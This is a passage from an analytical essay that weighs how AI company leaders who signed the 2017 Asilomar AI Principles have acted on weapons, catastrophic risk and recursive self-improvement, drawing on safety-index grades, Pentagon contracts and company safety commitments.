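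Google had published its own, broader rule against weapons a month before the pledge. It removed that rule from its AI principles in February 2025. Hassabis explained the new approach in a post with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They described a global competition for AI leadership, argued that democracies should lead, and said companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security.

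The change did not break the 2018 pledge. Google did not announce that it would build autonomous weapons, and Google DeepMind's promise not to help develop them was still on FLI's site. But the change is hard to reconcile with the spirit of Principle 18. In 2018 Hassabis had joined a group that chose to "hold ourselves to a high standard" because there were no international rules. Seven years later there were still none, yet he signed a statement that justified a lower standard by citing competition between states, which also drives arms races. A signatory could answer that deterring a hostile state is the best way to avoid such a race, and Principle 18 is vague enough to allow that answer.

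In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Neither the Principles nor the pledge prohibits military work in general, and the four companies accepted the contracts whether or not their leaders had signed.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and Anthropic then accepted a serious loss rather than drop its conditions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence work.

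This is the clearest costly signal on Principle 18 from any AI company. A company that did not care how the military used its model could have agreed to the government's terms and kept the business. Anthropic may have improved its reputation with customers and recruits, but it could not have been confident that this would make up for a conflict with its own government.

Anthropic's restriction still permitted a great deal of warfare. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, recounts a Washington Post report that linked Anthropic's technology to a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed around 120 girls. Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know how the military had used the system. He added that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision. He was right about the definition, and the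 2018 pledge has the same limit. Having a human make the final decision matters legally and morally, but it does not ensure that the person had time or reason to question the machine's advice.

The leader who gave up the most in support of Principle 18 may not have signed, while a leader who signed both texts defended removing a weapons rule. Tegmark, who had welcomed the voluntary pledge in 2018, responded to the Pentagon's ultimatum in February 2026 by saying that basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy". He wanted legislators to write the red lines into law.

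### Catastrophic risk

Under Principle 21, planning and mitigation must be commensurate with a risk's expected impact. A leader who complied would estimate the risk, publish the reasoning, spend accordingly and let outsiders check the result. Some estimates inside the companies are very high. Trent reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10%. Among eight billion people, a 10% chance means 800 million expected deaths. Anyone who accepts that figure would have to make an extraordinary effort to satisfy Principle 21.

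The main evidence of compliance is that the leading companies have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities the companies test for and what they will do if they find any. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. California's SB 53 now requires such frameworks, so having one is no longer evidence of a voluntary commitment.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) graded the companies' work in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, using mostly public documents and FLI's survey of the companies. The table gives the July 2026 results for the four companies most relevant here. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

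| Company | Founder or chief executive | Signature on the Principles | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Uncertain | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Apparently none | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Confirmed | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Confirmed | F | 0.65 | D | F |

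Existential safety, the category nearest to Principle 21, was the weakest across the industry. None of the nine companies scored above a D+, and six got an F. Since the previous winter, OpenAI's overall grade had fallen from a C+ and xAI's from a D.

The grades have limits. FLI campaigns for stricter rules and chose the indicators, although others did the grading. xAI did not answer the survey, so its score may partly reflect missing answers, a problem that also affected the study of the White House commitments. But missing answers are unlikely to explain the whole gap between xAI and the other companies. A company that takes catastrophic risk seriously would normally want to publish some of its reasoning, if only so that others could find mistakes in it.

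In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that they could verify its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November.

Inviting outside evaluators is better evidence of compliance with Principle 21 than a framework the company writes and applies itself, because a company with much to hide would be unlikely to invite them. The value of this evidence still depends on how freely the evaluators can report what they find.

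In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. Sutskever, a confirmed signatory, led it with Jan Leike, and OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The Principles call for efforts to mitigate AI risks to be "commensurate with their expected impact", and few companies have expressed that as a number. In May 2024 both men left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

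Sutskever then founded Safe Superintelligence, which said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Forgoing products is a commercial sacrifice, although investors supplied ample money. The new company also added a competitor to the field. His choices show a lasting interest in the subject of Principles 21 and 23, but a signatory with different views on the danger of racing might have refused to start another laboratory.

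### Recursive self-improvement

Principle 22 calls for strict control of self-improving AI. To meet it, a company would have to measure how much AI contributes to its research, decide in advance what level is dangerous, and have controls ready before reaching that level. According to Amodei, AI already helps build its successors, and this has been the main reason for much faster progress since about the summer of 2026.

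Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reported in June that Anthropic wanted all laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models started building their own successors. In September, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry and should be "pursued very carefully, if at all". By his account, the condition for slowing down was being met, but the companies still had no agreement.

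Principle 22 covers systems "designed to" improve themselves, so a company could claim that it does not apply to any of this because a model that writes code for engineers is a general tool. This is a fair reading of the words, but a weak excuse if, as Amodei says, such tools are now the main reason AI is advancing faster.

OpenAI's main safeguard is the halt it promises in its Preparedness Framework, while Google DeepMind's framework calls for stronger security around models that can speed up AI research. Both companies decide for themselves when these measures apply.

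Anthropic added a waiting period in November 2026. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research on making future models more capable, according to the commitment quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). This is much more precise than Principle 22 because it specifies a company, an activity and a duration. Amodei called it a "first small step" and an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the delay could grow over time.

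Häggström, who wants companies to stop rather than slow down, considered Anthropic's voluntary offer of a 14-day wait so inadequate that it left him almost speechless. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that dangerous capability was six generations of models away once self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Amodei himself wrote in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which over six generations would add up to 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months. His legal proposal would therefore come close to the time he says is valuable, unlike Anthropic's voluntary measure.

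Even these figures probably overstate the delay, because during each wait Anthropic's staff can continue their research with the previous model and competitors are free to use their newest ones. Amodei's best explanation for the gap between the two proposals is that a company that waited a long time alone would lose its lead without slowing the field much, whereas a law would apply to everyone. The explanation is sensible, but it means the strict part of the control depends on legislators.

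Musk's company, xAI, has told the public less about its work overall. The Index gives it a D for information sharing, compared with B- for OpenAI and Google DeepMind and B+ for Anthropic. Outsiders therefore have less information to judge how Musk, the best-known signatory, applies Principle 22.

### Comparison with Altman

If signing in 2017 had made leaders more careful, companies run by signatories should do better than similar companies run by non-signatories. The closest available comparison is OpenAI, run by Altman, who attended the conference but apparently did not sign. OpenAI scored slightly higher in the Index than Google DeepMind and far higher than xAI, both run by signatories.

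That result doesn't show that signing is useless or harmful. Sutskever signed while directing research at Altman's company, OpenAI, which therefore had a signatory near the top for seven years. The result also depends on which companies are compared. Mistral and DeepSeek, two younger companies whose heads do not appear among the well-known signatories, scored 0.33 and 0.47, both lower than Musk's xAI. Comparing xAI only with those two could suggest that signing helped a little. These companies also differ in country, age and wealth, any of which could matter more than whether their heads signed the principles in 2017.

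The leaders' later signatures are more revealing than the grades. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023, as the Center for AI Safety announced, but it required nothing of their companies. When FLI called in 2025 for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, Futurism's *Steves Unite* noted that Altman, Amodei, Suleyman and Musk had not signed. Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023, when xAI was just starting and had no large model to stop training. Whether leaders such as Altman and Musk signed seems to depend partly on how much the text would restrict their own companies.

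AI company leaders' good conduct after 2017 often has a cause that predates the Principles. Amodei, for example, was working on the risks of AI by 2016, and that interest could explain both Anthropic's policies and his signature, if he signed. Employees also exert pressure. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people at AI companies, nearly half of them at Anthropic, signed a public statement asking the US government to support work on ways to pace automated AI development. A chief executive who wants to keep such employees has a reason to slow down that is independent of the Principles.

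Bad conduct is no easier to attribute to a cause. Hassabis may have believed in 2018 that companies should stay away from weapons and changed his mind as relations between states worsened, or he may have lost an argument inside Google. Musk may never have intended to let the Principles restrict him, or he may sincerely believe that xAI makes the field safer. The public record fits each of these explanations, only one of which involves an insincere signature in 2017. It is also impossible to observe how the same leaders would have behaved if FLI had never written the Principles.

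Government pressure will make the comparison harder still. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and that three bills before Congress would let the government block dangerous models. A company that hires an auditor to meet that deadline will be doing what Principle 21 recommends, though its leader will have had little choice.
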